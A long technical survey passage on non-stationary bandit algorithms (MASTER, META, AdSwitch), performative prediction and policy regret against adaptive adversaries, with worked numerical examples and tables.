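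Gerogiannis and colleagues pointed this out in 2024 and calculated that the tests can trigger only in runs of at least 1.24 billion rounds. This figure fits the test with the factor of 54. By the same calculation, the other test could trigger from about 80 million rounds if δ were close to 1, which is unrealistic. For a two-armed bandit and the formulas that Wei and Luo propose, the minimum that Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate rises to 143 billion rounds. Gerogiannis and colleagues also show that MASTER's regret bound exceeds T, and so guarantees nothing, in any run of up to 4·10¹⁴ rounds. When the tests cannot trigger, MASTER behaves in practice like an algorithm that restarts at random times.

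The problem lies in the constants and logarithms, not in the idea of testing for excess regret. A user could lower the thresholds, but the proof would no longer apply. DAL's guarantee has a similar weakness, since its spacing condition also fails at ordinary horizons, but DAL's detectors can still raise alarms there if they use the learner's own observations.

### The dispute over MASTER's proof

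In the DARLING paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues also claim to have found an error in Lemma 17 of Wei and Luo's proof, which limits how long MASTER can go without starting a fresh copy of a given length after the environment has improved. At the beginning of a block, MASTER in effect tosses a biased coin for each possible start, and the block ends early if a test raises an alarm. They say Wei and Luo consider a round t in which the block is still running and the current estimate has fallen too low, and assume that the coin for that round still has its original odds. They object that when the block ends depends on the coin tosses, so knowing that it is still running changes the odds.

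This objection does not look decisive. MASTER's block is still running in round t if no test raised an alarm earlier, and the coin for a start in round t can't influence earlier tests. Knowing that the block is still running in round t therefore doesn't change that coin's odds. Similarly, if someone tosses a fair coin until the first head and a tenth toss takes place, its chance of heads is still one half, because only the first nine tosses determined whether it would happen. But if a twelfth toss takes place, the tenth can't have been a head.

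The condition on the estimate is less simple because the estimate in round t comes from whichever copy is active, so it can depend on whether a fresh copy starts in that round. This dependence affects only the round in which the estimate first falls too low. Counting from the next possible start would avoid the problem and should at most double the expected wait.

The critics add that removing the condition that the block survives wouldn't repair the lemma, because a new block with different starting times begins after an alarm. But by then MASTER has already made the random draws for the rest of the old block, and a proof can refer to them even if MASTER never uses them.

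None of this confirms the rest of the proof. The main text of the DARLING paper states that the error invalidates the regret bound, but its appendix says only that it could, and that an easy repair is doubtful. The critics also developed rival methods. The bound is therefore disputed but has not been refuted. Even if the objection is correct, it doesn't by itself affect AdSwitch, which also explores at random times but has its own proof.

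## Which changes justify starting again

Most of the algorithms described so far restart whenever they detect a change in some arm's rewards. After a restart, a bandit learner must find out again which arms are bad, and telling apart two arms whose means differ by 0.1 takes hundreds of plays. Many changes don't justify the extra plays. If the worst of ten arms gets even worse, for example, the learner should carry on as before.

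### Four measures of change

Researchers use four measures of how much an environment changes:

- N, the number of rounds in which any arm's reward distribution changes.
- S, the number of times a different arm becomes the best.
- V, the total variation, which adds up the largest change in any arm's mean in each round: V = Σₜ maxᵢ |μₜ₊₁(i) − μₜ(i)|.
- Ñ, the number of significant shifts, which are changes that leave no arm safe to keep playing. This measure comes from Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*.

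Suppose there are two arms and 100,000 rounds. Arm A has a mean of 0.6 throughout, and arm B starts at 0.5. The events in the table happen one after another, with thousands of rounds between B's temporary rises. The last row gives the regret rate for each measure, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is √(K·(count + 1)·T) for the three counts and (KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for the total variation.

| What happens to arm B | N | S | V | Ñ |
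|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves between 0.5 and 0.3, 20 times | 20 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Rises to 0.7 for 100 rounds and falls back to 0.5, five times | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Rises to 0.7 and stays there | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 11 | 6.2 | 1 |
| Regret rate | 2,530 | 1,550 | 4,990 | 630 |

Only the last event justifies a restart, but N counts every change. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) calls this quite pessimistic, because a good learner should not suffer when a bad arm changes but stays bad.

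S can also be large when the changes barely matter. Suppose B stays at 0.5 and A alternates between 0.501 and 0.499 every 100 rounds. The best arm switches 999 times, so the rate based on S is about 14,100. V is only 2, which gives a rate of 3,420. There are no significant shifts, so the rate based on them is 450. A learner that always plays B loses only 50.

Chen, Yang and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit*, found when the optimal regret depends on V instead of S. They compare the learner with a rival whose sequence of arms has at most s segments. The optimal regret is of order √(K·s·T) until s reaches K^(−1/3)·V^(2/3)·T^(1/3), and of order (KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for larger s, so allowing more switches no longer makes the rival harder to match. The threshold is about 124 in the first example, where the best sequence has 12 segments, and 58 in the second,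 where it has 1,000.

### The variation budget

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019) derived the rate for V in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-Stationary Rewards*. They assume that the learner knows an upper limit on V, called the variation budget, and that the means may change in any pattern within that budget.

The proof of the lower bound divides the run into blocks of b rounds. In each block, one randomly chosen arm has a mean of 1/2 + ε and the others have 1/2. If ε is about √(K/b), the learner can't reliably find the good arm before the block ends, so it loses about ε·b = √(K·b) per block. The changes between the T/b blocks use about ε·T/b of the budget V. Setting this amount equal to V gives b = K^(1/3)·(T/V)^(2/3) and a total loss of (KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

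For two arms, 100,000 rounds and V = 3, the blocks last about 1,300 rounds, the better arm leads by 0.04, and the total loss is about 3,900. The budget limits the sum of the changes but not their number, so the worst case is many changes, each barely detectable. This is why regret can grow as T^(2/3) even when V stays fixed, whereas a fixed number of changes allows regret to grow only as √T.

Rexp3, a simple algorithm, achieves this rate up to a factor of (log K)^(1/3). It restarts on a schedule, here about every 1,155 rounds, without testing for changes. Between restarts it runs EXP3, which draws arms at random, with more weight on those with higher estimated rewards. In simulations with two arms whose means followed sine waves, the regret of a version that forgets continuously grew as T^0.68 in runs of up to 300 million rounds.

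A wrong budget weakens the guarantee from Besbes and colleagues. Their bound doubles if the budget is eight times too high and quadruples if it is eight times too low. They left open whether a learner could do as well without knowing the budget, V.

### The definition of a significant shift

Let δₜ(i) be the amount that arm i loses in round t compared with the best arm in that round. Arm i has significant regret on the interval from round s₁ to round s₂ if

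δₛ₁(i) + … + δₛ₂(i) ≥ √(K·(s₂ − s₁)).

The first phase begins in round 1 with all arms counted as safe. An arm stays safe until it has had significant regret on some interval within the current phase, and these intervals can differ from arm to arm. A significant shift occurs in the first round by which no arm is safe. A new phase then begins, with all arms counted as safe again.

The square root is there because a learner finding the best of K arms can incur regret of about √(K·n) over n rounds, even in a stationary environment. If an arm loses less than that, staying with it adds no more regret than a restart might.

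With two arms and a gap of 0.1, the worse arm's loss over n rounds is 0.1·n, which reaches √(2n) at n = 200. Suppose A has been better than B by 0.1 for a long time, so B is already unsafe, and the two swap. If they swap back within 200 rounds, A is still safe and the reversal doesn't count as a significant shift. If the reversal lasts, the significant shift comes about 200 rounds after the swap. In general, the limit is K divided by the square of the gap, so with two arms it is eight rounds for a gap of 0.5 and 20,000 for a gap of 0.01.

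Losses from short reversals can add up. If the arms keep swapping every 100 rounds, A loses 10 in each reversal and becomes unsafe during the fourth.

### How META works

Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, adapts to significant shifts without needing any of the four measures as input. It divides the run into episodes and keeps two lists of arms. The master list contains the arms that no test has eliminated since the episode began, and the working list contains those META is currently playing.

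1. At the start of an episode, put all arms on both lists.
2. In each round, play an arm drawn at random from the working list.
3. If another arm's estimated lead over arm i, added up over some interval, exceeds a threshold, remove i from both lists.
4. At random times, start a replay. Put all arms back on the working list for m rounds and continue testing. Then return to the previous working list, minus any arms that the replay eliminated.
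5. When the master list is empty, start a new episode.

The test in step 3 uses the gaps between arms instead of each arm's mean. Suppose the working list has k arms and META receives a reward of x. To estimate arm j's total lead over arm i, META adds k·x if it played j, subtracts k·x if it played i, and adds nothing if it played any other arm. Each arm has a 1/k chance of being played, so the average contribution equals the true gap in that round, even if both means have just moved. For an interval of n rounds, with n at least K, the threshold is log T·√(C₀·K·n), where C₀ is a constant.

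In the first example, META soon eliminates B and plays only A. When B's mean rises from 0.3 back to 0.5, B earns higher rewards in a replay than before, but A still leads, so META eliminates B again and the episode continues. After B's lasting rise to 0.7, a long enough replay shows B in the lead, and META removes A from the master list. B is already off the list, so the list is now empty and a new episode begins. A detector that monitored B's mean could have triggered a restart in both cases.

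Replay lengths are powers of two, starting at 2. In the nth round after the start of an episode, a replay of m rounds begins with probability 1/√(m·n). Leaving out logarithms, META needs about K/δ² rounds of replay to detect that a discarded arm now leads by δ. At n = 10,000 with two arms, detecting a lead of 0.5 takes eight rounds, and replays of that length start about every 280 rounds. Detecting a lead of 0.1 takes 200 rounds, and replays of the next available length, 256 rounds, start about every 1,600 rounds. Multiplying each lead by the wait gives losses of about 140 and 160, so the loss while waiting is about the same for large and small leads, as with AdSwitch's checks.

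Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues independently developed a similar algorithm, ArmSwitch, by changing AdSwitch to look for a new best arm instead of a change in the gaps. It also restarts when it has eliminated every arm. Its regret is of order √(K·(S + 1)·T), ignoring logarithms, and it does not need S as an input.

### META's regret bound

Let ℓ₀, ℓ₁, … be the lengths of the Ñ + 1 phases. Suk and Kpotufe prove that META's dynamic regret is at most of order

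log³ T · (√(K·ℓ₀) + √(K·ℓ₁) + …).

The sum is largest when all phases have the same length, so the bound is at most a constant times log³ T·√(K·(Ñ + 1)·T). No learner can improve on the worst-case rate by more than logarithmic factors.

The proof first shows that META rarely restarts unnecessarily. Another arm's total lead over arm i can't exceed i's total regret against the best arm in each round. So if META's estimates are accurate, an arm that fails the test has had significant regret, and an empty master list means that a significant shift has occurred.

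The converse is harder, because an arm can lose to a succession of different best arms without trailing any one of them by much. In a phase of ℓ rounds, though, the last arm to become unsafe loses at most about √(K·ℓ). If the arm META is playing doesn't trail that arm by much in total, its own loss is small too. Otherwise, a well-timed replay will probably eliminate it before the loss grows much larger.

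Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is never worse than the rate for best-arm switches, because the number of significant shifts, Ñ, can't exceed the number of switches, S. An arm that stays the best throughout a phase incurs no regret and remains safe, so every significant shift requires at least one switch.

META's bound is also never much worse than the rate for total variation. If a phase of ℓ rounds ends in a significant shift, the arm that is best at the end was unsafe earlier in the phase, so at some point it was behind by at least √(K/ℓ). For it to catch up, some arm's mean must have moved by at least half that amount. Shorter phases therefore require more variation, and J phases of equal length require a V of at least J·√(K·J/T)/2. Solving for J and substituting into √(K·J·T) gives (2KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). Adding the regret of the last phase gives META a bound of order √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3),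 again times log³ T. This answers the question that Besbes and colleagues left open.

The logarithms matter in practice because log³ T is about 1,530 for T = 100,000, which makes the bound much larger than T. Suk and Kpotufe note that a different threshold reduces the factor to log K·log^(3/2)(KT), or about 30 for two arms, plus a smaller term. With the original threshold and C₀ = 1, it takes about 26,500 rounds to establish a gap of 0.1, compared with 200 in the definition. Suk and Kpotufe report no simulations, so their result shows which changes a learner can ignore but not how well META performs in runs of ordinary length.

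The guarantee assumes an oblivious adversary, who fixes all reward distributions before the first round. The means may change in every round, and the rewards may have no noise. An adaptive adversary, who could watch META, might keep B's rewards low during replays and raise them afterwards. A related guarantee is known to be impossible against adaptive adversaries.

Suk (2024), in *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, proves that regret can grow much more slowly than √T if one arm stays safe for the whole run and the gaps between arms are large. Garivier and Moulines's lower bound doesn't rule this out, because the hidden improvement in their proof lasts long enough to make every arm unsafe.

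### The price of not knowing how much will change

Zhang's results from October 2026 separate the part of the regret that comes from noisy rewards from the part that comes from having to check other arms. Let Q be a limit on the sum, over all rounds, of the largest reward variance of any arm. If the learner knows Q and V, the best worst-case regret is, up to one logarithmic factor,

min{T, K + √(KQ) + (KQVT)^(1/3) + √(KT)·min(V, √V)}.

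The four terms in the sum are the losses from trying every arm, estimating constant means, following changing means through noise, and checking for improvements in arms the learner isn't playing. For two arms, 100,000 rounds and V = 2, the sum is about 3,010 if rewards are as noisy as coin tosses. It falls to 800 if the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01, and to 630 if there is no noise.

Without noise, a learner that doesn't know V can do worse than this by the factor of order (T/K)^(1/4) mentioned earlier. The factor comes from comparing two cases. A learner that knows V = 0 loses only about K, and one that knows V is around 1/2 loses about √(KT). A learner that doesn't know which case it is in, and accepts a regret of r in the first, can lose about KT/r in the second. Its loss is then r/K times the ideal in the first case and √(KT)/r times the ideal in the second. Both ratios equal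 (T/K)^(1/4) when r = K^(3/4)·T^(1/4). For two arms and 100,000 rounds, that factor is about 15, ignoring constants. The constant in Zhang's proof is only 1/128, so the proven factor exceeds 1 only in runs of more than 268 million rounds per arm.

This is consistent with META's guarantee, which nearly matches the best rate for known V even though META isn't given V. META's bound includes √(KT) even if nothing changes. With very noisy rewards, any learner may lose that much in a stationary environment, so not being given V adds little to the loss. The extra loss appears when rewards have almost no noise and a learner given V could do much better than √(KT).

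It is an open question how well a single learner can exploit low noise without knowing Q or V. META's test adds noise even when rewards are constant. If two arms are on the working list and the reward is always 0.6, META estimates an arm's reward as 1.2 when it plays the arm and 0 when it doesn't, so the estimate has a variance of 0.36.

Regret against the best fixed arm, called static regret, may also suffer. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) notes that methods without prior knowledge focus on dynamic regret and may do worse on static regret. Its algorithm achieves the optimal rates for both, but it must be given the number of changes and works only without noise.

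### When the estimates matter too

A change that is harmless to reward may still matter to someone who needs an accurate estimate. In the first example, B's mean falls from 0.5 to 0.3 ten times, and META correctly does not restart. But suppose the arms are two districts and the ride-hailing company also tells drivers what they can expect to earn in each. An estimate for B that is 0.2 too high will mislead them, even if the company sends most of its drivers to A. A user concerned with risk may also need to know when the spread of an arm's rewards changes. Of the four measures, only N counts a change that leaves the means the same.

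For such users, significant shifts are the wrong measure because they leave out errors that don't affect the choice of arm. Squared error is more suitable, but Gafni and colleagues showed that even under this measure a learner doesn't need to detect every change. Their learner receives an observation in every round, and Zhang cautions that their guarantee doesn't extend to a learner that sees only the arm it plays.

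A bandit learner has to play bad arms to estimate them accurately, and this loses reward. If rewards are as noisy as coin tosses, estimating B with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 recent plays. With B at 0.3 and A at 0.6, those plays lose 30 units of reward compared with playing A. Repeating them every 1,000 rounds would lose 3,000 over the run, almost five times the rate of 630 for significant shifts, and this loss grows in proportion to T.

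A company that needs both could let META choose the districts and run a separate detector on each district's earnings. An alarm would reset only that district's estimate. The detectors would need extra forced plays, because a replay stops playing an arm once that arm is clearly behind, even if its estimate is still poor.

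## Environments that react to the learner

META's guarantee assumes that the learner's actions don't affect how rewards change, but in many environments they do. A bank that rates an applicant as risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. If the ride-hailing company publishes its demand forecasts, some customers will avoid the slots it expects to be busy. In such environments, the learner's decisions change the data it collects next, and each correction can cause a new change.

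### Predictions that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They describe the environment's reaction by a distribution map D(θ), the distribution of the data after the learner has deployed a model with parameters θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of that model on a data point z, the model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

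A model can be good in two senses:

- A performatively stable model has the smallest expected loss on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on these data gives the same model again.
- A performatively optimal model has the smallest performative risk, so it beats every other model when each is judged on the data that it would produce.

The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. In a version with loans and made-up numbers, half of a bank's applicants are risky and half are safe. The bank forecasts a default probability of 1/2 + θ for the risky ones and 1/2 − θ for the safe ones, and sets interest rates accordingly. These rates make the actual probabilities 1/2 + (0.2 + 0.2·θ) and 1/2 − (0.2 + 0.2·θ). The stable model has θ = 0.25 and correctly forecasts that 75% of risky applicants will default.

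The model that minimizes mean squared error has θ = 1/3. It forecasts that 83% of risky borrowers will default, but only 77% do. Its error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because higher interest rates make the outcomes of risky loans more predictable. An accuracy target can therefore reward the bank for pushing customers into default.

### When retraining converges

Most organisations respond to changing data by retraining on the latest data. Suppose a company publishes a demand forecast θ, and mean demand is then 20 − s·θ requests per slot, or zero if that is negative, where s measures how strongly customers react to the forecast. The company doesn't know this relationship and uses the mean it has just observed as its next forecast.

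| Round | Forecast, s = 0.5 | Forecast, s = 1 | Forecast, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 9 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 11 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 9 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 11 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 13.3 | 9 | 19.4 |
| 8 | 13.4 | 11 | 0 |
| 9 | 13.3 | 9 | 20 |

The stable forecast is 20/(1 + s), which is 13.3, 10 and 8 in the three cases. Each retraining moves the forecast to the other side of this value and multiplies its distance from it by s. With s = 0.5 the forecast settles at the stable value. With s = 1 it alternates between two values forever, and with s = 1.5 the swings grow until it jumps between 0 and 20. A change detector wouldn't help, because demand really changes after every new forecast.

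Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They measure the difference between two distributions by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. They make three assumptions:

- Changing the model by a distance d moves the data by at most ε·d.
- Moving a data point by a distance w changes the slope of the loss in θ by at most β·w. The slope also changes by at most β per unit of θ.
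- The loss is strongly convex, which means that its curvature in θ is at least γ everywhere.

Take two models that are d apart. Their data differ by at most ε·d, so the slopes of their expected losses differ by at most εβ·d. With a curvature of at least γ, the minimum can then move by at most (εβ/γ)·d. If ε < γ/β, every retraining brings the two models closer together, and the process converges to a single stable model. Getting from a distance d₀ to a distance δ takes at most

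log(d₀/δ)/(1 − εβ/γ)

retrainings, rounded up. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so in the taxi example the condition is s < 1. With s = 0.5, the formula allows 13 retrainings to get within 0.01 of the stable forecast, and the company needs nine.

If the loss is not strongly convex, retraining can cycle forever even when the environment reacts very weakly. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss β·y·θ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y = ε·θ. If the current θ is positive, so is y, and retraining chooses θ = −1. The next outcome is then negative, so retraining chooses θ = 1. The cycle occurs for any positive ε, although θ = 0 is stable.

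If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L per unit of movement in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where ε measures how strongly the data react to the model. A company that converges to a stable model therefore gives up little accuracy when the reaction is weak.

### The credit-scoring simulation

To see how retraining behaves with realistic data, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that uses logistic regression to predict defaults. They used records of 18,357 borrowers, about 45% of whom had defaulted, with ten features for each borrower. Simulated applicants could alter three features: their use of credit lines, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans. Each applicant weighed a lower risk score against the effort of altering these features, and the best response was to shift each of the three by −ε times its weight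 in the bank's model. A larger ε means that features are easier to alter. The alterations did not affect whether the applicant repaid.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when ε was large. In a version with two features, the bank ended close to the optimal model for a small ε and kept oscillating for a large one. The theorem's condition seems cautious. Perdomo and colleagues also tested a method that takes one gradient step per round instead of retraining fully. It converged for small ε even though no value they tried met the condition they proved for it.

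The borrowers' records were real, but the researchers chose the formula for how applicants reacted. They also let the bank see the whole population after each round, so there was no sampling noise. The simulation therefore illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how strongly real applicants react.

### Why old data can help

In the taxi example with s = 1.5, suppose the company sets each new forecast to the average of all the demand it has observed since its first forecast. The forecasts are 9, 6.5, 8.4, 8.1 and 8.0, staying close to the stable value of 8. Old data bias the estimate when changes come from outside, but here they damp the company's reaction to changes it caused itself. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) reports a similar effect in credit-scoring simulations, where retraining on a longer window of past data reduced the oscillations,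 although it could increase the loss before the model settled.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a much more general result that doesn't require the reaction to be weak or even continuous. They mention public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Students' actual chances jump at the cutoff, so a tiny change in the model can change the data considerably.

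In an extreme case, all students graduate if the forecast is at most 1/2 and none do if it is higher. No single forecast is stable, and retraining on the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. If the learner instead averages all past outcomes, its forecasts approach 1/2, which is the optimal forecast under squared error.

Farina and Perdomo's theorem concerns a mixture, in which the learner picks one of its past models at random each time it makes a prediction. Suppose the learner's regret against the best fixed model after T rounds is at most R, whatever data it receives. On the data that the mixture produces, no single model then has an expected loss more than R/T below the mixture's. The proof has two steps:

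1. The regret bound limits the average loss on the observed data. It holds even if each data point depends on the model the learner has just deployed.
2. The learner chooses each model before it sees that round's data point. The differences between observed and expected losses therefore average zero, and the bound carries over to the expected losses.

Refitting on all past data is such a method when the loss is strongly convex. If forecasts and counts both stay between 0 and 20, the theorem guarantees that after 10,000 rounds the mixture's mean squared error is at most 0.41 above that of the best single forecast on the same data. Randomising also avoids having to find a single stable model, which Farina and Perdomo report is PPAD-hard when the reaction is strong, even if such a model exists. PPAD is a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria, and nobody knows a fast algorithm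 for its hardest problems.

### When the world also changes by itself

Demand depends on the weather as well as on published forecasts. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model this by drawing each round's data from

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)·D(θ) + αₜ·Pₜ,

where Pₜ is a distribution that changes over time but doesn't depend on the model, and αₜ is its share. Data that don't react make retraining more stable. If half of the customers never look at the forecast and the other half react with s = 1.5, each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by 0.75, so the forecast no longer oscillates out of control.

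The stable forecast itself now moves with Pₜ. If it moves by 1 request per round, the company's error relative to it eventually stays below about 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. In general, if q < 1 is the largest factor by which a retraining can multiply the distance, Lee and Zrnic prove that the total excess loss compared with the moving stable model is at most

L/(1 − q) · (initial distance + total movement of the stable model),

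where L limits how fast the performative risk changes with θ.

Tracking the moving optimum requires exploration, because retraining never shows what data a different model would have produced. Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that makes small deliberate changes to the deployed model to estimate how the data would respond. For a model with d parameters and a convex performative risk, the method's regret is of order d·√T·(1 + V), where V is the total movement of the optimum.

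### Populations that respond slowly

A distribution map assumes that the population has finished reacting before the learner retrains. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the reaction can take years. A model of slow adaptation must also take the previous distribution as an input, because the next one depends on how far people have already adapted.

In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) therefore replace the distribution map with a transition map, dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ), where dₜ is the data distribution in round t. They give two examples of delay. In one, the population has k equal groups. The fastest group reacts to the current model and the slowest to the model from k − 1 rounds ago. In the other, a share δ of the data reflects the current model in each round, and the rest keeps the previous distribution.

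Their main theorem says that retraining in every round still converges if the transition map is not too sensitive, but the limit can be stricter than without delay. Suppose the outcome follows

dₜ = 1 + ε·dₜ₋₁ + ε·θₜ,

and the learner uses each outcome as its next forecast. Each forecast is then 1 + 2ε times the previous one, so the forecasts converge only if ε < 1/2. Without the term ε·dₜ₋₁, the limit would be 1. The delayed part of the reaction explains the difference. If the learner held its forecast constant, a rise of 1 in the forecast would eventually raise the outcome by ε/(1 − ε), which exceeds 1 when ε is above 1/2.

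One precaution is to wait until the population settles before retraining. Brown and colleagues prove that this also converges under similar conditions, but their bound for getting within a distance δ of equilibrium is on the order of log²(1/δ) rounds, compared with log(1/δ) for retraining every round. For the population with k groups, the two methods take similar numbers of rounds, and waiting requires fewer retrainings.

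Waiting can also make retraining unstable. In the example with s = 1.5, suppose demand moves only halfway towards its new level in each round. If the company retrains every round, starting with demand and the forecast both at 9, its next forecasts are 7.75, 8.06 and 7.98, because the slow response damps the oscillation. If the company waits for demand to settle before each retraining, it faces the full reaction, and the forecasts swing between 0 and 20 as before. Brown and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this example because the reaction is too strong.

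### Opponents with different memories

Performative stability depends on how other models perform on the data that the deployed model produced, so it doesn't show whether another model would have led to better data. This problem is more serious when the learner faces an opponent.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes the opponent by its loss functions, where fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) is the learner's loss in round t, between 0 and 1, if it has played actions x₁ to xₜ. The opponent can choose all these functions in advance without losing any power, because each one can assign a different loss to every possible sequence of actions.

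- An oblivious adversary uses functions that depend only on the current action xₜ.
- An adversary with memory m uses functions that depend on the current action and the previous m.
- A general adaptive adversary may use the whole history.

A fee for changing actions counts as an adversary with memory 1, as does Tit-for-Tat, which copies the learner's last move in the prisoner's dilemma. The population with k groups counts as an adversary with memory k − 1, although it isn't trying to harm the learner.

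### Why ordinary regret misleads

Let X₁, …, X_T be the learner's actions. Its ordinary regret is the expected value of

Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)

for the best fixed action y. The second sum replaces the current action with y but keeps the learner's earlier actions. It thus describes a rival who always plays y while the opponent reacts as if the rival had played the learner's moves, which could never happen in a real game.

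An opponent can punish one opening move forever. Suppose that if the learner plays A in round 1, every action has a loss of 1 in all later rounds, and if it plays anything else, every action has a loss of 0. A learner that opens with A has a total loss of 999 over 1,000 rounds. Any other opening would have given it a total loss of 0, yet its ordinary regret is zero, because after the opening move all actions have the same loss in every round.

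Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, in which the opponent reacts to the rival's own actions. It is the expected value of

Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y),

again for the best fixed y. The two definitions agree for an oblivious adversary, whose losses don't depend on earlier actions.

In some games, low ordinary regret even guarantees a bad result. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives the learner 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does in that round. The learner's ordinary regret against always defecting therefore equals the number of times it has cooperated, so a learner with low regret must defect almost always. Against Tit-for-Tat, such a learner earns about 1 point per round, while always cooperating would earn 3, so its policy regret is about 2 points per round.

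### Unbounded memory forces linear policy regret

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with the opponent who punishes the opening move:

1. The opponent knows the learner's algorithm but not the outcome of its random draws. It chooses the action y that the learner is most likely to play in round 1. With K actions, the probability p of this move is at least 1/K.
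2. If the learner opens with y, it loses 1 in every later round. Its expected loss is p·(T − 1).
3. A rival who always plays some other action loses nothing.

The policy regret is therefore at least (T − 1)/K. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, that is about 500. Exploration can't reduce it, because the learner has to make the decisive move before it receives any data.

Arora and colleagues also consider an opponent that doesn't rely on a single decisive move. It imitates EXP3, and in each round it sets the loss of each arm equal to the probability that EXP3 would play it. EXP3 ends up playing all arms about equally often and loses about 1/K per round. A player who stuck to one arm would lose much less, because the imitated EXP3 would gradually play that arm less often, which would reduce the arm's loss.

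### Holding each action for a block

If the opponent has bounded memory, the learner can repeat an action for longer than that memory lasts. The opponent then reacts as if the learner had always played that action. Waiting for a population to settle before retraining uses the same idea.

Arora and colleagues turn any bandit algorithm into a block version by dividing the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds. At the start of each block, the algorithm picks an action, and the learner plays it throughout the block. The algorithm then receives the block's average loss as if it were the loss of a single round.

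Suppose the opponent has memory m, smaller than τ, and the original algorithm has an ordinary regret of at most R(J) after J rounds. The policy regret of the block version has three parts:

- The algorithm makes T/τ choices. Its regret on the block averages is at most R(T/τ), and each block contains τ rounds, which gives τ·R(T/τ).
- In the first m rounds of a block, the opponent still remembers actions from the previous block. The ordinary comparison can differ from the policy comparison by at most 1 in each of these rounds, which adds up to at most m·T/τ. In the remaining rounds, the two comparisons agree.
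- An incomplete block at the end adds at most τ.

For an algorithm with a square-root bound, R(J) = a·√J, the total is

a·√(T·τ) + m·T/τ + τ.

Longer blocks increase the first term because the algorithm makes fewer choices, and reduce the second because the opponent's memory matters less often. If τ grows as T^(1/3), both terms grow as T^(2/3). Much shorter or longer blocks make one term grow faster.

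EXP3's regret bound is √(7·J·K·ln K). For two arms this is about 3.1√J, so a is about 3.1. The table gives the policy regret bound over a million rounds against an opponent with memory 1.

| Block length τ | Fewer choices | Opponent's memory | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,900 | 100,000 | 109,900 |
| 47 | 21,400 | 21,300 | 42,700 |
| 200 | 44,100 | 5,000 | 49,300 |
| 1,000 | 98,500 | 1,000 | 100,500 |

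The paper's formula gives a block length of 47. The bound of 42,700 is nearly 14 times EXP3's ordinary regret bound of about 3,100, but it still shrinks as a share of T as T grows. In 2012, Arora and colleagues had no lower bound to show whether a learner could do better than T^(2/3).

Against Tit-for-Tat, a block of 47 cooperative moves earns an average of at least 2.94 points per round, while a block of 47 defections earns at most 1.06. The algorithm can therefore learn that cooperation is better, which it could not learn from the payoff of a single cooperative move because Tit-for-Tat reciprocates only in the next round.

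The learner can use blocks without knowing m, but the bound then grows in proportion to m + 1. If it knows m, it can ignore the first m losses in each block. The algorithm then faces an oblivious adversary, so a weaker regret guarantee is enough. The learner can also lengthen the blocks in proportion to m^(2/3), which makes the bound grow only as m^(1/3), so an eightfold increase in memory doubles it.

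Blocks also work if the rival may switch actions up to S times. Each switch affects at most one block and adds at most τ to the bound. However, the underlying algorithm must have low ordinary regret against such rivals, and the usual settings for achieving this depend on S.

### An unknown number of switches

AdSwitch and META don't need to know how often the best arm changes, but their guarantees assume an oblivious adversary. Marinov and Zimmert (2021) prove in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* that no learner can match these guarantees without that knowledge against an adaptive adversary, even under ordinary regret.

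If the learner knows S, it can achieve a regret of order √(S·K·T), ignoring logarithms, against the best sequence of arms with at most S switches. Now suppose it doesn't know S, and its regret against the best fixed arm is at most c·√(KT). Marinov and Zimmert prove that for every S above a constant times c², an adaptive adversary can force a regret of at least order

min{(S/c)·√(KT), T}

against the best sequence with S switches. The theorem requires more than three arms and a sufficiently large T. To match the known-S rate for a particular S, the learner needs a c of about √S, so no single c works for every S.

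The table shows the tradeoff for four arms, a million rounds and S = 100, leaving out constants. If the learner knew that S was 100, its regret would be about 20,000.

| c | Regret against the best fixed arm | Regret against 100 switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 66,700 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

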